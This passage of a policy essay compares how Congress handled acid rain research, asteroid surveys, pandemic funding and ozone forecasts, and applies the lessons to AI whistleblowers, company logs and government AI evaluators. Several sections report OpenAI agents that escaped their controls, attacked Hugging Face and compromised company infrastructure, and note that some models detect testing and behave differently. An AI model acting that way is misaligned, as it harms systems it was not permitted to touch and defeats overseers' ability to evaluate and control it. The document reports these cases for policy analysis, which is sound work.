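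In February 2015 Raúl Grijalva, the senior Democrat on the House natural resources committee, wrote to seven universities about academics who had questioned mainstream climate science or climate policy, including Judith Curry, John Christy and Roger Pielke Jr. He asked who funded them, which was reasonable because witnesses' disclosure forms did not cover private money. But he also asked for drafts of their testimony and their correspondence about it, and later conceded that asking for the correspondence was an overreach. The inquiry did not change the scientific evidence, and the University of Colorado's investigation cleared Pielke of suspicion over corporate funding.

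In September 2025 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, accused the National Academies of partisanship and demanded documents about their review of the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger health. Congress may properly ask how a body funded largely by federal contracts chooses its panels, but if Comer was worried about balance, he had at least as much reason to ask how Chris Wright had picked his five like-minded authors. The review was not out yet, so Comer could not have found an error in it. The Academies published it later that month, and his inquiry did not change its conclusion.

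### What an AI employee may say

A 1912 law protects the right of federal employees to give information to Congress. It did not stop OMB from editing Hansen's testimony, but it gave him and Gore a legal basis for objecting. Employees of private AI companies have no such general right, and their contracts can discourage them from speaking even after they leave.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, though Vox then published company documents containing the provision with his signature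 on them. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise within days.

A contract like this cannot lawfully stop someone from answering a subpoena truthfully, but legislators subpoena only people they know about. The agreement mainly kept former employees from coming forward. Kokotajlo told senators in 2026 that he had resigned partly to speak more freely, so the terms on which people leave affect who testifies.

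Legislators have begun to respond with protections for whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report serious AI dangers to regulators or Congress, even where no law has been broken. It was still in committee at the end of that year. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It may not protect an engineer with other duties who discovers such a danger. New York City's whistleblower bill was still a proposal when the council held its hearing in October 2026.

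Council members at that hearing asked about researchers whom OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's witness, said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason. She added that the company had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan. A company may dismiss someone for giving away trade secrets, but information about an agent that escaped its controls can be both a trade secret and something the public needs to know, and OpenAI itself decided which mattered more.

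OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking. He said he had shared a harmless document on safety with outside researchers, and that managers also resented a memo he had sent the board about weak security. No neutral body has examined the two sides' accounts, though a whistleblower law could provide one.

Dwyer's answer also shows that a subpoena threat may achieve little. According to the council's speaker, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came to New York only after the council threatened subpoenas. But a company can send a representative who was not involved in the decisions that members want to ask about. Members also had little time to press anyone, because 14 panels were scheduled that day. To learn why OpenAI fired the researchers, the council would have to summon whoever made the decision, or the researchers themselves.

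### Who may see the logs

METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Kokotajlo complained to senators that METR saw only one incident in its six days at OpenAI, and said at least one rogue swarm had seriously compromised the company's own infrastructure. He compared METR's position to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and did not take part in the investigation. Still, a study of one incident cannot establish how often such incidents happen, which senators need to know to judge whether the break-in was a freak event.

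The first half of the test justifies demands on AI companies that would have been excessive in Karl's case. Hausfather could check NOAA's work without reading anyone's email because the temperature readings were public. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged while attacking Hugging Face are equivalent to those readings, even though they resemble private correspondence, because an outside specialist can't check what the agents did, or why, without them. A committee that subpoenaed the logs of every such incident, from every frontier company, would be asking for evidence rather than opinions. It would need to handle the logs securely, since they may also describe how to repeat an attack.

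## Commissioned research as a reason to wait: the US acid rain programme

A committee that finds the evidence insufficient can also pay for new research. Congress commissioned research on acid rain in 1980, and for the rest of the decade opponents of pollution controls cited the unfinished research as a reason to vote no. The research cost at least half a billion dollars, and both chambers approved controls before the final report was published.

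### The programme and its questions

Coal-burning power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in clouds and can fall as rain or snow hundreds of miles away. By the late 1970s scientists suspected that emissions from Midwestern power plants were killing fish in the lakes of New York, New England and eastern Canada. The Acid Precipitation Act of 1980 set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) and gave it ten years to study the causes and effects of acid rain and recommend what to do.

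Six federal bodies directed NAPAP through a council under the head of the EPA. From 1985 a single director of research oversaw seven task groups, which studied subjects ranging from smokestacks to forests and building stone. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, puts spending at $17.4 million in fiscal 1982 and $85.7 million in 1987. Schindler's *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992) gives totals of $570 million and more than 3,000 scientists.

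Riordan's *Acid Deposition* lists the questions that researchers and policymakers settled on in 1983 and 1984. They wanted to know how many lakes and streams acid rain had acidified, how many more it would acidify if it continued, and whether it was damaging forests. They also asked what it would cost to cut emissions, and how a cut in one region would change the acid that fell on another. Riordan, who managed part of the research for the EPA, pointed out that even with full answers, Congress would still have to make a political judgement about how much to pay to save a lake.

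### "Do more research"

Legislators already had some answers. In 1981 a National Academy of Sciences committee called acid rain an important environmental problem and concluded that acid deposition in sensitive areas would have to fall by about half. In 1983 another academy committee found that deposition was roughly proportional to emissions across eastern North America as a whole. Schindler chaired the 1981 committee, so he is not a neutral critic of NAPAP.

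Opponents of controls, mostly from Midwestern states with high-sulphur coal, replied that controls might cost $4 billion a year for 20 years. They wanted to see what earlier cuts had achieved and to "do more research before making a decision". The coal company Consol said existing rules were "more than adequate" while scientists investigated. Janetos recalls in *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience* that William Ruckelshaus had returned to run the EPA partly to repair the damage his predecessor had done. But early in 1984 Ruckelshaus had to tell senators that the administration wanted to double research spending before it decided on controls. NAPAP's budget then rose from $28.7 million to $64.9 million in a year, according to GAO.

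The same uncertainty helped end treaty talks with Canada in 1982. Canadian scientists had found acidic lakes where rain brought more than 25 to 35 kilograms of sulphate per hectare each year, and none where it brought less than 20. They proposed 20 as a limit that would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. The Americans objected that some Scandinavian lakes were acidic at only 10, and that nobody knew whether the lakes in the Canadian data were typical. Riordan presents the objection as scientific caution, whereas Schindler says that the US government had replaced its experienced negotiators with junior scientists who doubted there was a problem. The Scandinavian lakes were a poor argument for waiting, because if lakes can turn acidic at 10 kilograms, a limit of 20 may be too lenient.

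NAPAP's delays then prolonged the argument. It had promised assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989. In December 1985 its officials told a Senate committee to expect the first one the following spring, but the new director was rewriting it and it did not appear until September 1987. The annual reports came out up to 13 months late. They never contained a policy recommendation, because officials thought the science too uncertain to support one. Through fiscal 1985 NAPAP had spent $6.7 million preparing assessments, about 5 per cent of its budget, and it then cut back the economic analysis that the law required.

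### Counting acid lakes in 1987

When the interim assessment finally appeared, its summary gave the impression that "there is not much to worry about", according to *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism* (Roberts, 1987). The summary said that acid rain had acidified only a few lakes and did little or no harm to crops and forests, and that abrupt change was unlikely at current pollution levels. These findings strongly supported the Reagan administration's case against new controls. *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that environmental groups attacked the summary but not the three volumes of science behind it.

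The finding about lakes depended on the pH threshold the assessment used. NAPAP counted lakes below pH 5, but critics cited studies from Scandinavia, Canada and the United States in which biological damage began just below pH 6. A lake at pH 5 is ten times as acidic as one at pH 6. J. Laurence Kulp, the director who had rewritten the assessment, later published figures for both thresholds in the magazine *Regulation* (Kulp, in *Acid Rain*).

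| Region | Share of lake area below pH 5 | Share of lake area below pH 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adirondacks (New York) | 2% | 10% |
| Northeast | 1% | 6% |
| Upper Midwest | 0% | 2% |
| Southern Blue Ridge | 0% | 0% |
| Mountainous West | 0% | 0% |

Raising the pH threshold from 5 to 6 makes the affected area five times as large in the Adirondacks and six times as large in the Northeast. Kulp defended the lower threshold, arguing that few fish species can sustain populations below pH 5. He added that some lakes were below pH 6 before industry existed because natural rain is acidic.

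Measuring by area also gave small lakes little weight, and NAPAP left out lakes of less than 4 hectares. If a district had one healthy lake of 90 hectares and ten acidic lakes of 1 hectare each, ten of its eleven lakes would be acidic, but they would make up only 10 per cent of the lake area. NAPAP's survey would have found no acidic lakes there.

Schindler's better objection was that NAPAP should have measured how much each lake had changed. His group had deliberately acidified a Canadian lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05, making it about 28 times as acidic. The lake lost roughly a third of its species, but NAPAP's standard would have classed it as undamaged. Measuring change would also have answered Kulp's point about naturally acidic lakes. Researchers could reconstruct a lake's past acidity from dated algae fossils in its sediment, because different algae live at different pH levels. They had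 already presented such results for the Adirondacks at scientific meetings, but the interim report omitted them.

Kulp resigned, and soon afterwards a NAPAP representative retracted the summary at a congressional hearing. Under Kulp's successor, James Mahoney, the programme invited outside criticism and accepted that damage begins below pH 6. It concluded that acid rain had caused the acidity in 47 per cent of the acidic lakes and 75 per cent of the acidic streams in the eastern United States. Kulp was right that the problem within the United States was modest, at least by his definition of an acidic lake. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported that only 4 per cent of the lakes sampled were acidic and that NAPAP had found no evidence of harm to crops. But NAPAP did not count Canada's acidified lakes, which Schindler put in the hundreds of thousands.

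### The vote comes first

President Bush proposed sulphur controls in 1989. The same year George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power plants, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. The Senate passed its bill in April 1990 and the House in May, and Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments that November. The amendments required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 million tons below their 1980 level, a cut of about half, and then capped them. NAPAP published its integrated assessment in 1991.

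The final draft would not have settled the debate anyway. The Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reported that the draft called acid rain a "long-term problem" that required controls, but not a crisis, and that both supporters and critics of steep cuts welcomed it.

Legislators relied on older and cheaper work. Besides the academy reports, they had *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants* (1984), by Congress's own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which framed the choice as one between environmental risks and the cost of cleaning up. They also had a way to lower that cost, through a system of tradable emissions allowances. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) reviews its history. Each allowance permits one ton of emissions. If one plant can cut a ton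 for $200 and another needs $800, the second can pay the first to cut the ton instead, which saves $600 overall. Trading works best if the location of the cuts within the region matters little, which is roughly what the academy had concluded in 1983. NAPAP spent millions of dollars on a detailed computer model of the same question, but the model was not ready in time to influence the law. Schindler thought it went little further than the academy's educated guess.

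In its 1991 report, the programme's own Oversight Review Board, chaired by the economist Milton Russell, praised much of the science but judged that NAPAP had not given policymakers usable information when they needed it. The board argued that research findings have little value to a legislature until someone interprets them for the decision at hand, and that assessment should therefore have taken priority over research.

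EPA (1999) credited NAPAP's research with revealing the broad effects of acid rain, though the academy had described many of these before NAPAP published anything. A stronger defence of NAPAP is that its lake survey gave later researchers a baseline. EPA scientists could report that a quarter to a third of the affected lakes and streams in three regions were no longer acidic. After 1990 NAPAP also evaluated the costs and benefits of the new law. One of its reports found that the controls had brought benefits "at a fraction of the predicted cost", according to the White House OSTP's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. NAPAP (2011) warned that the cuts were still too small for the most sensitive areas to recover fully. This work justifies the research but not waiting for it, since scientists could have surveyed the lakes while power plants were cutting emissions.

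The largest benefit of the controls was to human health, which NAPAP had studied little. In 2005 Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that the controls would be worth $122 billion a year by 2010, at a cost of $3 billion. More than nine-tenths of the benefit came from better health, mainly because people were breathing fewer fine sulphate particles. In the early 1980s those who favoured waiting had assumed that widespread environmental damage was unlikely within 5 to 10 years, which was a fair guess about lakes but did not take human health into account.

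### When a study is worth waiting for

Waiting for research can still be sensible. Suppose the controls cost $4 billion a year for 20 years, as the opponents' figures have it, and are equally likely to bring benefits of $10 billion or $2 billion a year. Acting at once then brings an average net gain of $2 billion a year. If a study shows which benefit is correct, Congress can adopt the controls only if they are worthwhile. The net gain is then $6 billion a year if the benefit is high and nothing if it is low, an average of $3 billion a year, but it starts only once the study is complete.

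| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once and never revise | 20 × 2 | $40 billion |
| Study for 5 years, then decide | 15 × 3 | $45 billion |
| Study for 10 years, then decide | 10 × 3 | $30 billion |
| Act at once, study for 5 years, then keep or drop the controls | 5 × 2 + 15 × 3 | $55 billion |

In this example, it is worth waiting for a five-year study but not for a ten-year one. The best option is to impose the controls while the study runs, provided that dropping them later would save all of their future cost. Dropping the acid rain controls would have saved only part of it, because a utility cannot recover the money it has spent on filtering equipment.

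The calculation also assumes that Congress decides as soon as the study ends. The 1980 law set an end date for the research but no date for a vote. By contrast, when the academy advised waiting on CFCs in 1976, it limited the wait to two years. Supporters of sulphur controls bargained for three conditions before they agreed to more research. Opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, the research had to be likely to narrow that gap within five to ten years, and Congress had to fund the research. These conditions gave NAPAP better questions, but nobody agreed on what would happen if the answers were late or incomplete.

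Without such an agreement, the existing rules stayed in force, and anyone who liked those rules gained from every delay. Congress could have written a default into the law, such as moderate cuts beginning in 1988 unless it voted otherwise. Coal companies would then have wanted the research finished quickly, although environmental groups might have welcomed delays. Interim findings would also have mattered more, since legislators would have needed them before the deadline.

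### How much evidence AI rules should need

Opponents of AI regulation have also asked for more evidence first. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries used similar appeals to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate. It prints three unattributed quotations for readers to place, one from a 1965 witness on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer on climate and one from a 2024 letter about SB 1047. The quotations are strikingly similar, but people would use the same words about a danger that turned out to be imaginary.

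In their main argument, Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, such as releasing a certain model, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules make companies produce evidence that they otherwise have little incentive to publish. By February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 measures the paper recommends, a government institute for AI.

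In *Science* in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued for putting evidence first. They want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They see clear evidence of present harm from scams, fake intimate images and biased systems, but only partial evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. A 2024 version said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues complained that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed industry ties. The *Science* article lists such ties and acknowledges that tobacco companies exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation.

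The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also wants testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, reports of harm and legal protection for outside researchers. They disagree mainly over the burden of proof. A marginal-risk test works well for a chatbot that repeats what is already in a library, but less well for loss of control, because no older technology provides a baseline and the first conclusive evidence might be a disaster.

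Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration alone but less so for all 15 measures together. A more serious weakness, judging by NAPAP's history, is that none of the measures obliges a legislature to decide anything once the evidence arrives. The programme produced a final report of over 6,000 pages, and Congress voted without it. Bommasani's group comes closer by recommending "if-then" protocols, which fix in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears, but it leaves the details to future work. Such a protocol would also need to cover cases where the evidence never arrives, perhaps because a company has not run the test.

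A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 combines study with a temporary rule. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If Congress did not act on the plan, the compulsory tests would continue until the programme expired after seven years.

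## Funding after the warning: asteroid surveys and pandemic preparedness

Congress accepted the warnings about asteroids and pandemic influenza much more readily than the one about acid rain, and it passed laws on both in 2005 and 2006. Funding the work every year afterwards was harder. By 2019 NASA was spending about forty times as much on asteroids as it had ten years earlier, while the two main federal grants for health emergencies had lost about half their purchasing power since 2004.

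### Ninety per cent of the large asteroids

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed close to Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The House science committee then asked NASA for two studies, one on finding such objects faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. The first, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), concluded that the greatest risk came from objects more than 1 km across and that a search would probably give several decades' warning of an impact. At the existing rate of discovery, a nearly complete census would take several centuries, but an international network of new telescopes could finish it in about 25 years.

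The astronomer David Morrison presented this plan to a House subcommittee in March 1993. In 2002 he reminded members that hardly anyone outside the committee had supported it at the time (Morrison 2002, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). Nobody built the network. In May 1998 NASA told another House hearing that it would find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects over 1 km within ten years. According to Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi*, NASA reached that goal in twelve years on $3 million to $5 million a year, mainly by fitting existing telescopes with better electronic cameras.

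An expected-loss calculation shows how good a purchase this was. The National Research Council estimated in 2010 that a 1 km object hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years. Suppose that such an impact killed a quarter of the world's 8 billion people:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 2,900 deaths a year

This is an average over a very long period, and in almost every year the actual number is zero. Astronomers have now calculated the orbits of more than 90% of the large asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The remaining danger over that century comes from the less than 10% still undiscovered, so the expected loss falls to at most 290 deaths a year. The survey work cost NASA roughly $50 million in total.

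### The 2005 law and its missing money

In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. These are much fainter and far more numerous. By the council's figures, one hits about every 30,000 years, and most would land in the sea or on thinly populated ground. Even if each killed a million people, expected deaths would be only about 33 a year.

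Congress provided no money for the new goal. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that in most of the next five years NASA's asteroid programme received less than $4 million, which was less than the travel budget of NASA's headquarters staff. Casey Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, an advocacy group for space exploration, attributes the later growth mostly to interests other than planetary defence. In 2010 the White House proposed a fivefold increase, partly on the grounds that astronauts might visit asteroids. The same budget request cancelled a return to the Moon, and later that year the White House directed NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025. It proposed to double the programme's budget again for 2014, when NASA wanted to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and first had to find a suitable one.

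On 15 February 2013, before Congress had provided the money for 2014, an object 18 metres wide exploded above Chelyabinsk in Russia, breaking windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. The House science committee held hearings in March and April. When a member asked what NASA could do about an asteroid due in three weeks, its administrator, Charles Bolden, answered that people should pray. EarthSky's *NASA on asteroid defense* took its headline from the exchange. Donna Edwards, a Maryland Democrat, said that the committee had been at the forefront of policy on these objects for two decades (Edwards (2013), in *Threats from Space*), which was true, though much less so of funding.

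SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says the Chelyabinsk explosion galvanized interest in the threat. Dreier notes that the White House had settled its 2014 request before the explosion, so Chelyabinsk can't have prompted that increase. It may still have made later increases easier. The 2005 survey would not have found an object as small as the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk.

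The biggest funding increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that struck a 160-metre asteroid called Dimorphos in September 2022 to test whether a collision could change its path. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around its larger companion by more than half an hour. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. Congress had begun paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier suspects that this had much to do with the Maryland laboratory that ran the mission, which had no other planetary spacecraft to build.

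NASA missed the 2020 deadline. It had found 24 per cent of the 140-metre objects by September 2014 and about 45 per cent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90 per cent in about 2047. It is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that can find dark asteroids from the heat they give off, including some that approach from the direction of the Sun. The telescope should launch by June 2028 and reach the 90 per cent goal after 10 to 12 years of operation, roughly twenty years late.

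Underfunding has made the telescope more expensive. It needed $170 million for 2023, but NASA asked for only $40 million and Congress gave it $90 million. NASA replanned the mission, moving the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raising the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. For 2026, however, Congress provided $300 million, more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The sunshade reached the company assembling the spacecraft in May 2026, ahead of schedule. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, but an appropriations committee had proposed $283.7 million to keep the launch on time (AGU (2026)).

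### Pandemic money comes in bursts

On 1 November 2005, as bird flu spread from Asia into Europe, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza. Congress approved $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June, mostly for vaccines, antiviral drugs and the capacity to make them. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of December 2006 put an assistant secretary of health in charge of preparedness. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medicines that have no ordinary market.

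Congress approved more large sums after outbreaks had begun: about $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. The Zika money came seven months after President Obama had asked for $1.9 billion. Meanwhile, the two routine preparedness grants shrank. One pays for staff, laboratories and planning at state and local health departments, and the other helps hospitals prepare for a surge of patients.

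| Fiscal year | Asteroids and planetary defence | Health department grants | Hospital grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $3–5 million | about $920 million | about $515 million |
| 2010 | $5.8 million | about $760 million | about $425 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | about $655 million | about $255 million |
| 2019 | $157 million | about $675 million | about $265 million |

Prices rose by about 35 per cent between 2004 and 2019, so the two grants together bought about half as much in 2019 as in 2004. They were still six times as large as the asteroid budget, and pandemics were a much greater danger than asteroids. Influenza pandemics killed roughly 52 million people between 1918 and 2017, or about 520,000 a year on average. Nearly all of those deaths came from the 1918 pandemic. Without it, the average is a little over 20,000 a year, still several times the expected annual deaths from large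 asteroids before surveys began.

Legislators had several reminders of pandemic risk between 2015 and 2019. In October 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, led by former senator Joseph Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, reported that nobody was in charge of the government's scattered programmes. It recommended putting the vice president in charge and drawing up a single budget. Senate and House committees questioned health officials about pandemic readiness in 2018. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave senators the annual threat assessment, in which the intelligence agencies judged that the country "will remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic". A House subcommittee questioned officials about influenza preparedness again on 4 December 2019.

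Several programmes shrank or ended in those years. Part of the Ebola money had paid the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to help 49 countries detect outbreaks, and by early 2018 the agency was planning to withdraw from most of them as the money ran out. In May 2018 the White House dissolved the National Security Council's directorate for global health security. The official who took over its work said he had merged it with related teams and the work continued, so the effect is disputed. PREDICT, a foreign aid programme that searched for dangerous viruses in animals, lost its funding in September 2019 after ten years and about $200 million. The national stockpile had distributed tens of millions of respirator masks during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them.

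Congress renewed the preparedness act in June 2019 and authorized $385 million a year for the hospital grants. An authorization sets how much Congress may spend, but Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation. For 2020, it appropriated about $275 million for the grants.

Support for pandemic preparedness did not last even after COVID-19. Many of the act's provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress had not passed a full renewal by the end of 2025. Congress had created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but the office had almost no staff by mid-2025. That August, the health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. It said the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections, a judgement that many specialists rejected. In January 2026, the United States left the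 World Health Organization, and *Nature* reported that the main federal institute for research on infectious diseases would no longer prioritize pandemic preparedness.

### Why the asteroid money lasted

A countable target seems to be only part of the explanation. "Find 90 per cent by 2020" let auditors state the shortfall in one number, and the inspector general held it up as a model, in contrast to NASA's vague aim of contributing more to international cooperation. After the deadline passed, Congress ordered annual reports until NASA reaches 90 per cent. But the same target brought in almost no money between 2005 and 2010. A count also helps only if it measures the danger. PREDICT could report that it had found about a thousand new viruses, but nobody knew how many there were in total or which ones could cause a pandemic.

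Having one responsible agency makes it easier to see who has failed. Responsibility for pandemic preparedness is divided among the departments of health, defence, agriculture and homeland security and thousands of local health departments, which the Blue Ribbon panel considered its central weakness. But one responsible agency did not guarantee funding for asteroid surveys, since NASA was also solely responsible for them in the years when they received little money. Its planetary defence office had little bureaucratic power, with only one full-time civil servant in May 2025.

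Low cost does little to explain why the two budgets diverged, because asteroid funding grew as the programme became more expensive. The two health grants made up about 1 per cent of the money Congress voted for the health department in 2019, while the asteroid programme made up 0.7 per cent of NASA's budget. Visible events would have favoured pandemic funding, since pandemics and epidemics killed many people in those years and the Chelyabinsk explosion killed nobody. No industry had much reason to oppose either warning, and vaccine makers stood to gain from preparedness. The lack of opposition may explain why Congress accepted both warnings so easily, but it can't explain the difference in funding.

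A better explanation is that the asteroid programme came to consist largely of building spacecraft. A half-built telescope has a contractor, a launch date and a cost that rises visibly if Congress delays it, whereas a health department that loses 3 per cent of its grant leaves a post vacant and nobody outside notices. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) supports this explanation, projecting that planetary defence funding will fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, once the telescope is due to be in space. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* reports that the White House's request for 2027 likewise protected missions close to launch while cutting research grants across the board. The search for asteroids may therefore soon depend on the kind of routine budget that failed to sustain pandemic preparedness.

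Asteroid funding lagged for five years and then grew partly because NASA planned to send astronauts to an asteroid, which is a fair objection to using it as a model. But the survey target remained after NASA abandoned those plans, and it gave the programme a reason to continue.

Another objection is that preparedness money may not buy much protection. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries and put the United States first and Britain second. Both later had high death rates from COVID-19. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between such scores and infections, but it did find fewer infections in countries whose people trusted the government and each other. In 2023 some of the index's creators replied with an analysis that adjusted for the age of each population and used excess deaths, which depend less on how many cases a country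 reports. Higher-scoring countries then did better on the whole, though the United States remained an exception. They had a stake in the answer, but both corrections are reasonable because rich countries have older people and count their dead more thoroughly. Even so, the index is a weak guide for a legislature deciding what to fund, because the country it ranked first performed worst among rich countries.

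### Money for government AI evaluators

The United States and Britain both set up public bodies to test frontier AI after the warnings of 2023. The American body has had three names, most recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

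In cash terms, the centre receives about what NASA's asteroid search did in 2011. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into law. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) gives the proposed budget as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the current sum, and says Republicans hope to pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January. The bill would only authorize that money, and the hospital grants show that Congress can appropriate far less than it authorizes.

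Britain's institute has a steadier record and more money, about £66 million a year. It tests models before and after release and researches how to make AI safe. But no statute guarantees its existence or lets it demand a model, so a future government could shrink it without asking Parliament to change the law.

Neither body has a target as clear as NASA's. Legislators could set one, such as requiring the evaluator to test 90 per cent of new frontier models before release and publish the results within a month. Only a few companies build such models, so the models would be easier to count than undiscovered asteroids. A published count would also have shown immediately that the American centre had gone quiet, which Congress began asking about in August.

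However, the count would measure work done rather than danger removed. An asteroid's orbit stays predictable for decades, and observing the asteroid does not change its path. An AI test result applies to one model, which the company may replace within months, and some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. AI evaluation therefore resembles the health grants more than the telescope, because the money mostly pays for skilled people whose work is never finished. It may need funding for several years at a time, since it has no partly built spacecraft to discourage budget cuts.

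Government testing also needs a clear role. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models and rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on severe AI risks, would have independent organisations review the companies (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss its evaluator or limit what the evaluator sees, so someone independent of the company must be able to check.

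In November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give that job to the National Security Agency instead. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model. Congress could therefore weaken the reviews without repealing the law, by funding too few reviewers.

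## Measured damage as vindication: the ozone hole and the warming record

Legislators find it easier to keep paying for protection once somebody has measured the damage. Scientists reported measured damage to the ozone layer eleven years after Rowland and Molina's paper. The IPCC first cautiously agreed with Hansen about global warming seven years after his 1988 testimony. People now say that events vindicated these witnesses. Strictly, a witness is vindicated when later evidence shows that the disputed claim they actually made was right. The climate warning meets that standard better than the ozone warning does.

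### Shrinking forecasts

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that in 1979 the National Academy of Sciences expected half of the eventual ozone loss to occur within 30 years. In April 1982, Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) reported "Estimates Halved", and by 1984 the Academy had cut its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent.

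New measurements of reaction rates explain only part of the fall. Rowland and Molina recalled that the early models varied only the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere, while later ones also included increases in carbon dioxide and methane. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Under some assumptions about future gas levels, a few models even showed total ozone rising. The academy changed the word "Reduction" in the title of its 1982 report to "Changes" in the title of its 1984 report.

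Congress routinely received these figures because the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to report to it on ozone every two years. The agency commissioned the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) to meet that requirement. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) later fairly criticized the predictions for having "fluctuated wildly". But the low estimates were no more reliable than the high ones, because all the models left out the same process.

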